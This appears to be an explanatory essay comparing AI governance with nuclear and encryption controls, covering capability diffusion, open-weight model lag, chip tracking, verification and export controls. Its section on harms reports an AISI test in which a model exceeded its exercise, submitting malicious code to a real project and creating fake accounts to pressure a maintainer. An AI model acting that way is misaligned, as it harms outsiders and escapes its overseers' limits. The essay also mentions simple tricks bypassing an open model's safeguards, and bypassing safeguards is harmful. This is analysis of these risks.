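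Skills matter more for general-purpose technologies than for weapons, because people in many industries have to work out how to use them. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most by spreading such a technology through their whole economy, which takes many ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading mechanical engineering skills, and its economy pulled ahead. Even in the United States, factories took decades to adopt electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920.

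These delays protect against misuse less than they might seem to. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to change the labour market slowly because firms must build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, but they point out that attackers can skip these steps. A hospital may need years to bring AI into its computer security, while an extortion gang needs only a working program. However, a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, which are much harder to copy than a file.

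### The attempt to control encryption

The United States tried for years to control encryption as a weapon while it was becoming a general-purpose technology. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies until the 1970s, when banks began to need it and academics published methods that anyone could program. American export rules put encryption software on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

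By the early 1990s officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, but 40 bits allow only about 1.1 trillion, too few to stop a determined attacker. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The government did not restrict printed books in the same way, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book that people abroad could scan. Prosecutors dropped the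 case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the American constitution and that the licensing scheme was unlawful. A three-judge appeals panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the hearing took place.

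The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's milder export rules. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that had backed Bernstein, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that year. In January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the authorities.

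Court rulings were only part of the reason. American software firms complained that they were losing sales, and a 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. AI Frontiers argues more generally that export controls encourage buyers to look for substitutes.

The controls did have an effect. Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it, but most people used whatever came with their software, and Netscape shipped a web browser with weakened encryption abroad for years. Weak encryption outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported it and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

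Encryption is an imperfect guide to AI. Zimmermann could write his program on a home computer, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of costly chips. Encryption also mainly protects its users, so its spread made online shopping and banking safer but police surveillance harder. Bernstein won his rulings because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that argument may not extend to billions of trained parameters that nobody can read. The comparison is closest after a developer has released a model's weights, because the model is then a file on other people's computers, as Pretty Good Privacy was, and cannot be recalled through export rules.

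### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether spread defeats a policy depends on what the policy is meant to control. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target covers the most advanced models at any given time, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few developers can afford it and governments can watch them. But once somebody has built a model with a given ability, the cost of building another falls quickly, and the number of people to watch grows.

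Toner, a former OpenAI board member, imagines a world where bombs need ever less uranium, at ever lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants, as they do now. Eventually ordinary soil would contain enough uranium for a bomb, and anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect. Inspectors would have to be more intrusive and would catch less. Toner thinks AI, unlike nuclear technology, has developed this way, because a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

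This account applies to misuse by terrorists and criminals, who need only a model that is good enough. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival needs the most advanced models, so restricting chips may help it even if last year's models are widely available. Toner accepts this and calls the delay before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", a time to prepare defences.

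### How fast the cost of a capability falls

Suppose that reaching some ability costs C today and that the cost halves every h months. After one halving it is C/2 and after two it is C/4, so it falls to a budget B after log₂(C/B) halvings. The wait is therefore

t = h × log₂(C/B) months

If the first developer spends $100 million and an attacker has $10,000, the cost must fall by a factor of 10,000. That takes about 13.3 halvings.

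MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a fast estimate of the halving time, based on the compute (processing power) used to train models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median halving time across levels is 2.9 months, and a weighted average is 2 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects slower estimates of 6, 7½ and 8 months.

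| If the cost halves every | It falls from $100 million to $10,000 in |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 27 months |
| 2.9 months | 39 months (3.2 years) |
| 6 months | 80 months (6.6 years) |
| 8 months | 106 months (8.9 years) |

The range is wide, partly because the studies measure different things. An older estimate of about 7½ months uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the first phase of training, whereas MIRI's figures include the later phases, in which developers have recently made large gains. The MIRI analysis projects that compute needs will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold. If rates in that range lasted, the wait in this example could be anywhere from 21 months to 13 years.

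Treating compute as money is also a simplification. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, but a developer must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, which may not get cheaper at the same rate. A trend measured over two or three years may not continue through 13 halvings.

These figures matter only to someone who has to train a model from scratch. If a company releases the weights of an equally capable model after four months, everyone else can use it from then on. With a halving time of 2.9 months, training would still cost about $38 million then, but a user would pay only to run the model. One large open-weight release can therefore give people a capability years before they could afford to train it themselves.

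Running a model is cheap by comparison. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network. A long attempt cost about $85 with closed models from the American company Anthropic, $46 with the Chinese company Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. The largest open models are too big for an ordinary laptop, but people can rent suitable machines by the hour.

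### How far open models are behind

Open-weight models now trail closed models of the same ability by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

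The gap between open and closed models looks longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reached the figure in its title by comparing Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models.

The two results are compatible because they concern different skills and different models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet available in October. Even within cybersecurity, the measured gap depends on the kind of test. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven on the simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up in this field.

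The estimated gap also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months for early 2026 when it counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was clearly better, after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the estimate was six months.

Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on the public sets, but eight to ten months on sets that their makers keep private. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily to the public questions. Companies also do not release some of their best models, so comparisons of released models understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

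Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a practical example of such a gap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into systems) by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made such restrictions pointless. That conclusion was premature, since in July CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open model GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

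GLM-5.3 made Uren's argument much stronger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks with selected partners, then released them under a licence with few restrictions. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The restrictions on Mythos Preview seem to have given defenders about five months at most before attackers could download a model with the same kind of ability, though not necessarily the same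 skill.

### Copied outputs and stolen weights

Developers can also narrow the gap by training a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford bought 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that followed instructions in a similar way. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley soon found that such imitations mostly copied the better model's style and remained much worse at tasks their examples did not cover.

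In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. One of these smaller models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is true, open models catch up as quickly as they do partly because their developers have access to closed ones. A company can limit that access by blocking suspicious accounts, but if it sells answers to the public, it cannot stop every customer from saving them.

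Stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model at once. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta had shared that model fairly widely, and the most advanced closed models are better guarded, but a thief who got in could take one before its release and skip the wait. The published gaps would not reflect the theft if the thief kept the model secret.

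## Can computer chips do for AI what fissile material does for nuclear control?

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the chips that developers need to train models, because a thief can copy a trained model's weights but can't copy the chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, and the American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre,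 and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. The study assesses only technical feasibility. A halt would also need the agreement of the countries where these firms operate.

Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

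### Chips and fissile material compared

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the world | About 1,800 tonnes, mostly in states with nuclear weapons | About 20 million advanced chips |
| Civilian demand | Small | Accounts for most sales |
| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | A few years before they fail or newer chips outclass them |
| Substitutes | None | Older chips in larger numbers, rented chips, better algorithms |
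| Evidence of misuse | Material is missing from the stock | The chip is still in its rack |
| Does a fixed amount mean a fixed danger? | Roughly | No |

Chips are easier to control than fissile material in one respect, because their useful life is short. A country that loses its supply of new chips falls behind within a few years, whereas plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb.

The number of chips is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced chips but traced only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites, so a treaty that required owners to declare their chips would account for many more.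 Still, 300,000 undeclared chips would be enough for thirty clusters of 10,000.

Inspectors also have to account for what each chip does. Unlike stolen plutonium, a chip used for a forbidden task stays in place, so counting chips would not reveal the violation.

### The size of a training run

Regulators usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

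Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend some of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds) comes to

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a requirement that lapsed in 2025. The cluster in the example would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, while 32,000 chips would reach it in 90 days.

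The same formula shows how accurate the accounting must be. A data centre with 100,000 chips, working at 40 per cent utilisation, does about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. An operator who diverted 2.5 per cent of that could secretly complete the run in the example. Plutonium accounting at Rokkasho has the same weakness. For chips, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power meters alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

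### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations allows more dangerous models each year as algorithms improve. At the slow estimate, the computation needed halves every 8 months, so a developer could match the example run with about 3,500 chips of the same type after one year and 1,250 after two. At the fast estimate, it halves every 2.9 months, and the developer would need about 570 chips after one year and 32 after two.

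DeepSeek's V3, the model that nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a ninth of the example run. A threshold set at the size of the example run would not have covered V3.

Developers can also split a training run between sites. Ten data centres with 1,000 chips each could together do the work of the example cluster, and each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Slow connections between sites make this less efficient, but Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Daley describes a run divided among companies or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, since inspectors may know about every site without realising that all of them are training the same model.

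A threshold on training also misses the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and give better answers when they do. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 per cent of the puzzles in one reasoning test, and about 88 per cent when its developers let it use 172 times as much computation. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities in this way without a new training run.

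By contrast, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, has stayed at 8 kilograms. If it had fallen as fast as the quicker AI estimate implies, it would have dropped to 26 grams in two years.

### How inspectors might check on chips

Proposals for checking chip use are fairly recent. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested that software built into each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how it produced those snapshots. Inspectors would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Later designs develop these ideas or replace the parts that depend on trusting the chip.

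**Chip registries** record who owns each chip and where it is. Some would also record what the chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that operators could probably falsify a registry that listed only the general type and size of each job. A fuller registry would store the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model needed to repeat the job. Inspectors could then rerun short sections and check whether the results match.

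**Data-centre inspection** needs the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require permanent on-site checks at declared clusters, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The draft also suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need much faster connections than ordinary use of a finished model.

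In **hardware attestation**, a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. This could give inspectors the most detailed view, but they would have to trust the chip's maker and be sure that the owner had not tampered with the chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Some researchers therefore prefer separate devices that both sides can examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, but it would not help find undeclared clusters.

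**Minimal disclosure** is meant to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network record what the chips are doing, but the operator keeps the records. The inspectors receive only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash does not reveal the record, but the two will no longer match if the operator later alters the record. The inspectors can then pick records at random, and the operator must submit them to a secure computer that outputs only an agreed result, such as whether the run stayed within the limit.

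Random checks can detect widespread falsification with a small sample. If 1 per cent of the records are false, and the secure computer can recognise a false one, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the same check has a 97 per cent chance of missing it, so the sample must be much larger if a single hidden job matters.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, all of which a cheat would have to defeat: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could introduce the last three, which rely on people, fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work if a cheat's accomplices stayed loyal. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats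 could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their design covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect undeclared sites to be the weakest point. Inspectors could still monitor chips in known buildings even if a few hundred chips were enough for a violation. But a hidden site with that many chips looks much like any other commercial building, employs few people and leaves few traces in public records.

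Governments may be as reluctant to accuse each other over AI as they have been under the chemical weapons treaty, so Uppsala University (2026) proposes that unusual computing activity automatically trigger AI inspections. No government would then have to make an accusation, but false alarms could be frequent because many ordinary businesses use chips irregularly.

### When better monitoring is also better spying

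Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Daley is less optimistic. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declared run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The monitors could then also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national security work.

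Many brief reports can together reveal a good deal. Daley suggests that a series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that breaks in chip use could show how reliable its equipment is. An analyst might combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. Governments must also consider what AI tools could extract from stored reports years later.

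Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop. A government that fears such analysis provides less information, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets. Better tools for analysing the data help monitors detect cheating, but they make it riskier to hand over data. The two governments may end up with less room for agreement than before.

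In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers the access inspectors need but also lowers the access a state can safely give. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe limit falls faster than the need. Daley offers no measurements to settle this, but the satellites the superpowers used to verify missile limits show that the outcome can be favourable. Both governments were going to take the photographs anyway, so the treaty exposed little extra information. Daley's argument is strongest for information that a state would reveal only because of an agreement.

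He proposes that the inspected side should be able to check what monitors have collected, kept and disclosed. He also wants rivals to test equipment together before they negotiate, as seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which offers some encouragement about secrecy. But AI monitors would have to work quickly, because detecting a forbidden run after the developer has copied the finished model would be too late to prevent the violation.

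### American export controls, 2022 to 2026

The United States already uses chips as a point of control, mainly to hold back China rather than to verify an agreement. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A later rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), says that AI systems can improve military planning and logistics, and that developing such systems takes advanced chips.

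The 2022 limits applied to chips that had both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection speed test and adding a limit on processing power relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 to fit the new limits. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 but decided in July to allow them again.

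BIS also widened the controls in December 2024, restricting more chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set licensing rules for chip exports worldwide and added controls on the weights of some closed models. In May 2025, just before most of these rules were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework.

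The United States then loosened its policy towards China. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. From 15 January 2026, officials considered applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supplies for American customers, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this family in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

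Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and sold computing time to Chinese technology firms. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated, but this did not stop them from renting computing time from someone else.

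A US rule announced on 16 November 2026 directly addresses the renting of computing power. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre. Data centres abroad that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese firms must obtain licences within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts systems used by online shops and social media companies, so officials still have to distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary ones. It also formally ended the 2025 framework, which the government had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. During those 18 months, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

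Smugglers have found other routes. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, which would be enough for fourteen clusters the size of the one in the example. American officials have also investigated whether Megaspeed diverted chips illegally, though the company says it complies with the law.

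Companies that break the rules can face large fines. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that the American firm Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chip-making machines to China through South Korea without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the machines and the largest the law allowed.

The controls seem to have limited China's supply of chips more than the quality of its best models. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China are about 5.5 per cent of the world total, although this leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Yet China's best open model is about three months behind the best public closed one. It might have been level or ahead without the controls, or further behind without distillation from American models. A shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a model and how many experiments researchers can run,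 which test scores don't measure.

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi had still not resolved their differences over AI chips and export controls when they met on 19 November.

### Is a temporary bottleneck enough?

An AI Frontiers article from June 2025 argues that AI has no input that can be kept from others the way plutonium or enriched uranium can. It says that chips come closest, but that smuggling has undermined even tight controls on them. It predicts that Chinese companies will learn to make better chips in time and that better algorithms will reduce the number of chips developers need. The article compares nuclear export controls to a cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

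This is a good argument against expecting chips to stop the spread of AI permanently, but a weaker one against using them to gain time. AI Frontiers itself says that export controls give the controlling country "a window of time" before competitors catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that half the advantage from such bottlenecks will last five to ten years. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing these figures, so the figures are best read as a rough guess.

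Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips because they think nobody can verify an AI treaty. Supporters of a treaty want to use the same control over chip supply to enforce one. These aims may conflict. A government that cannot legally buy chips has little reason to let foreigners count the ones it has, and every smuggled chip makes a future registry less complete. Baker and colleagues suggest that a supplier that could check how customers used its chips might not need to ban sales to a whole country.

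AI Frontiers makes another point that partly undermines its conclusion. A state gains a great deal from its first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with performance. A nuclear control that lets through enough plutonium for one bomb has therefore failed badly, but a chip control that leaves a rival with half as many AI chips may still slow its research and limit how widely its armed forces can use AI. Chip controls would hardly affect a criminal who needs only one model and can download it.

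### Can large clusters be verified?

Large clusters of chips are a partial exception to Vaynman and Volpe's prediction that limits on AI will be almost impossible to verify. A foreign government can find a building with 10,000 chips and estimate from its power supply how much computation it could do, but it cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a model to choose military targets or to answer customers' questions. An agreement to declare large clusters and report the biggest training runs is therefore much more practical than a ban on training military AI. Even checking the reported size of runs would require monitoring equipment that no rival states have yet tested against each other.

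Better algorithms also limit how long this exception lasts. Suppose a dangerous ability first takes 10²⁷ operations to produce, or about 320,000 chips running for 90 days. Once the computing requirement has halved five times, 10,000 chips could produce it in the same 90 days, and that is about the smallest cluster that satellites reliably detect. This would take 14 or 15 months if the requirement halves every 2.9 months, and 40 months if it halves every 8. Faster chips or a run split between sites would shorten this period. Governments could use the time to prepare for the ability to spread, but afterwards they could no longer count on finding every cluster capable of producing it.

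## How do the harms differ?

A nuclear weapon can kill tens of thousands of people within seconds. The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 had killed roughly 140,000 people by the end of that year, and many modern warheads are several times as powerful. The victims of a nuclear attack would usually know who attacked them. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radar tracks the flight, and scientists can analyse the debris for clues to where the nuclear material came from.

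Nuclear deterrence relies on being able to identify an attacker and threaten something it values. The few governments that have nuclear weapons all have cities and armed forces to lose. The threat of retaliation is credible only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, which is why several nuclear states keep some of theirs on submarines.

Threats of retaliation do not prevent errors and accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Governments therefore also control who can fire a weapon. Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that only the president can order an American launch. Missile crews work in pairs so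 that no officer can fire alone. Coded locks called permissive action links stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked.

Gibbons observes that the head of an AI company who releases a model also makes a decision that could affect millions of people, but any harm comes later, through the people who use it. A lock on the launch decision does little to prevent that harm.

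### Misuse, accident, structure and a system's own conduct

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three classes of harm, including misuse and accidents. Misuse is the most familiar, as when a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails. Deterrence works less well against a small group than between nuclear states, because the group may have no territory to threaten. The group might also disguise its attack as a country's, as Kyle Chan warns in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. An accident happens when a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.

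Structural harm arises when a technology changes circumstances in ways that lead even careful, well-meaning people to make dangerous choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the railways of 1914. Armies mobilised by interlocking train timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all. Historians still dispute how much this contributed to the First World War. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even if neither used AI in the fighting.

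Many cases belong to more than one class. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared a jerky ride would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineering alone would not have removed that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that structural harm needs rules or agreements that bind all competitors, which are much harder to establish between countries than within one.

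With AI, harm can also start with the system's own conduct. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme would treat this as an accident, but an AI agent, unlike an ordinary fault, can look for another route when something blocks it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated an example from its own tests in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

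AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. The incident shows that a model can target outsiders without anyone telling it to, but it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had given the model a hacking task and removed its safeguards. Threats of retaliation would not deter a model as they do a government, though a court could hold the model's developer responsible.

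### How electricity changed warfare

A general-purpose technology can also shift military power without anybody using it as a weapon. Ding and Dafoe traced how armed forces adopted electricity from the 1870s to the Second World War. Many writers of the time expected a decisive electric weapon, and one predicted in 1896 that destructive rays would revolutionise war. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry was still worried enough about a German "death ray" to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a weapon unlikely and was more interested in using radio waves to detect aircraft, an idea that became radar.

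The real changes were less dramatic and affected almost everything. Searchlights protected forts at night. Electrical instruments let one officer aim and fire all of a battleship's heavy guns together, and about half the British battle fleet could do this by 1914. Radio let admirals coordinate distant ships, but it also let their enemies listen in. Even specialists failed to predict this. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains did not want orders from shore.

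Electricity also strengthened armed forces by increasing industrial production. Britain had 154 aircraft when war began in 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with such increases, although government money and a huge wartime workforce must also explain much of Britain's.

They argue that countries with strong electrical industries gained most from electricity, and test this by comparing Russia's record on electricity with its record on submarines. Russia's best submarines in 1914 matched foreign ones, but the country had few electrical engineers and imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg that August, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. German commanders learned its marching orders from its radio messages, and about 100,000 Russian soldiers became prisoners. The comparison makes it less likely that Russia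 was simply bad at adopting new technology, but it is only one case.

If negotiators had tried to ban electric weapons in 1896, they would probably have outlawed rays that were never built and overlooked radio. A state that falls behind in a general-purpose technology like radio also has no attack to retaliate against and no violation to report.

Ding and Dafoe suggested in 2021 that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI followed electricity's timetable. That estimate may still be right for armed forces as a whole, but it already looks too late for attacks on computer networks.

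### What a ban costs

A ban on warheads takes little away from civilians, although supporters of deterrence would say that it removes a safeguard against war. A ban on a useful technology also destroys the benefits. It is better than having no rule only if

r × p × H > L

Here p is the yearly chance of a disaster, H is the cost of that disaster, r is the share of the risk that the ban removes, and L is the value of the benefits lost each year.

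Suppose a technology brings $500 billion of benefits a year and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. A complete ban would remove only 60 per cent of the risk, because some states and criminals would ignore it. A narrow rule, such as checks on customers who order certain DNA sequences, would remove 30 per cent of the risk and only $10 billion of the benefits.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Rule | Expected harm prevented | Benefits lost | Net result |
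|---|---|---|---|---|
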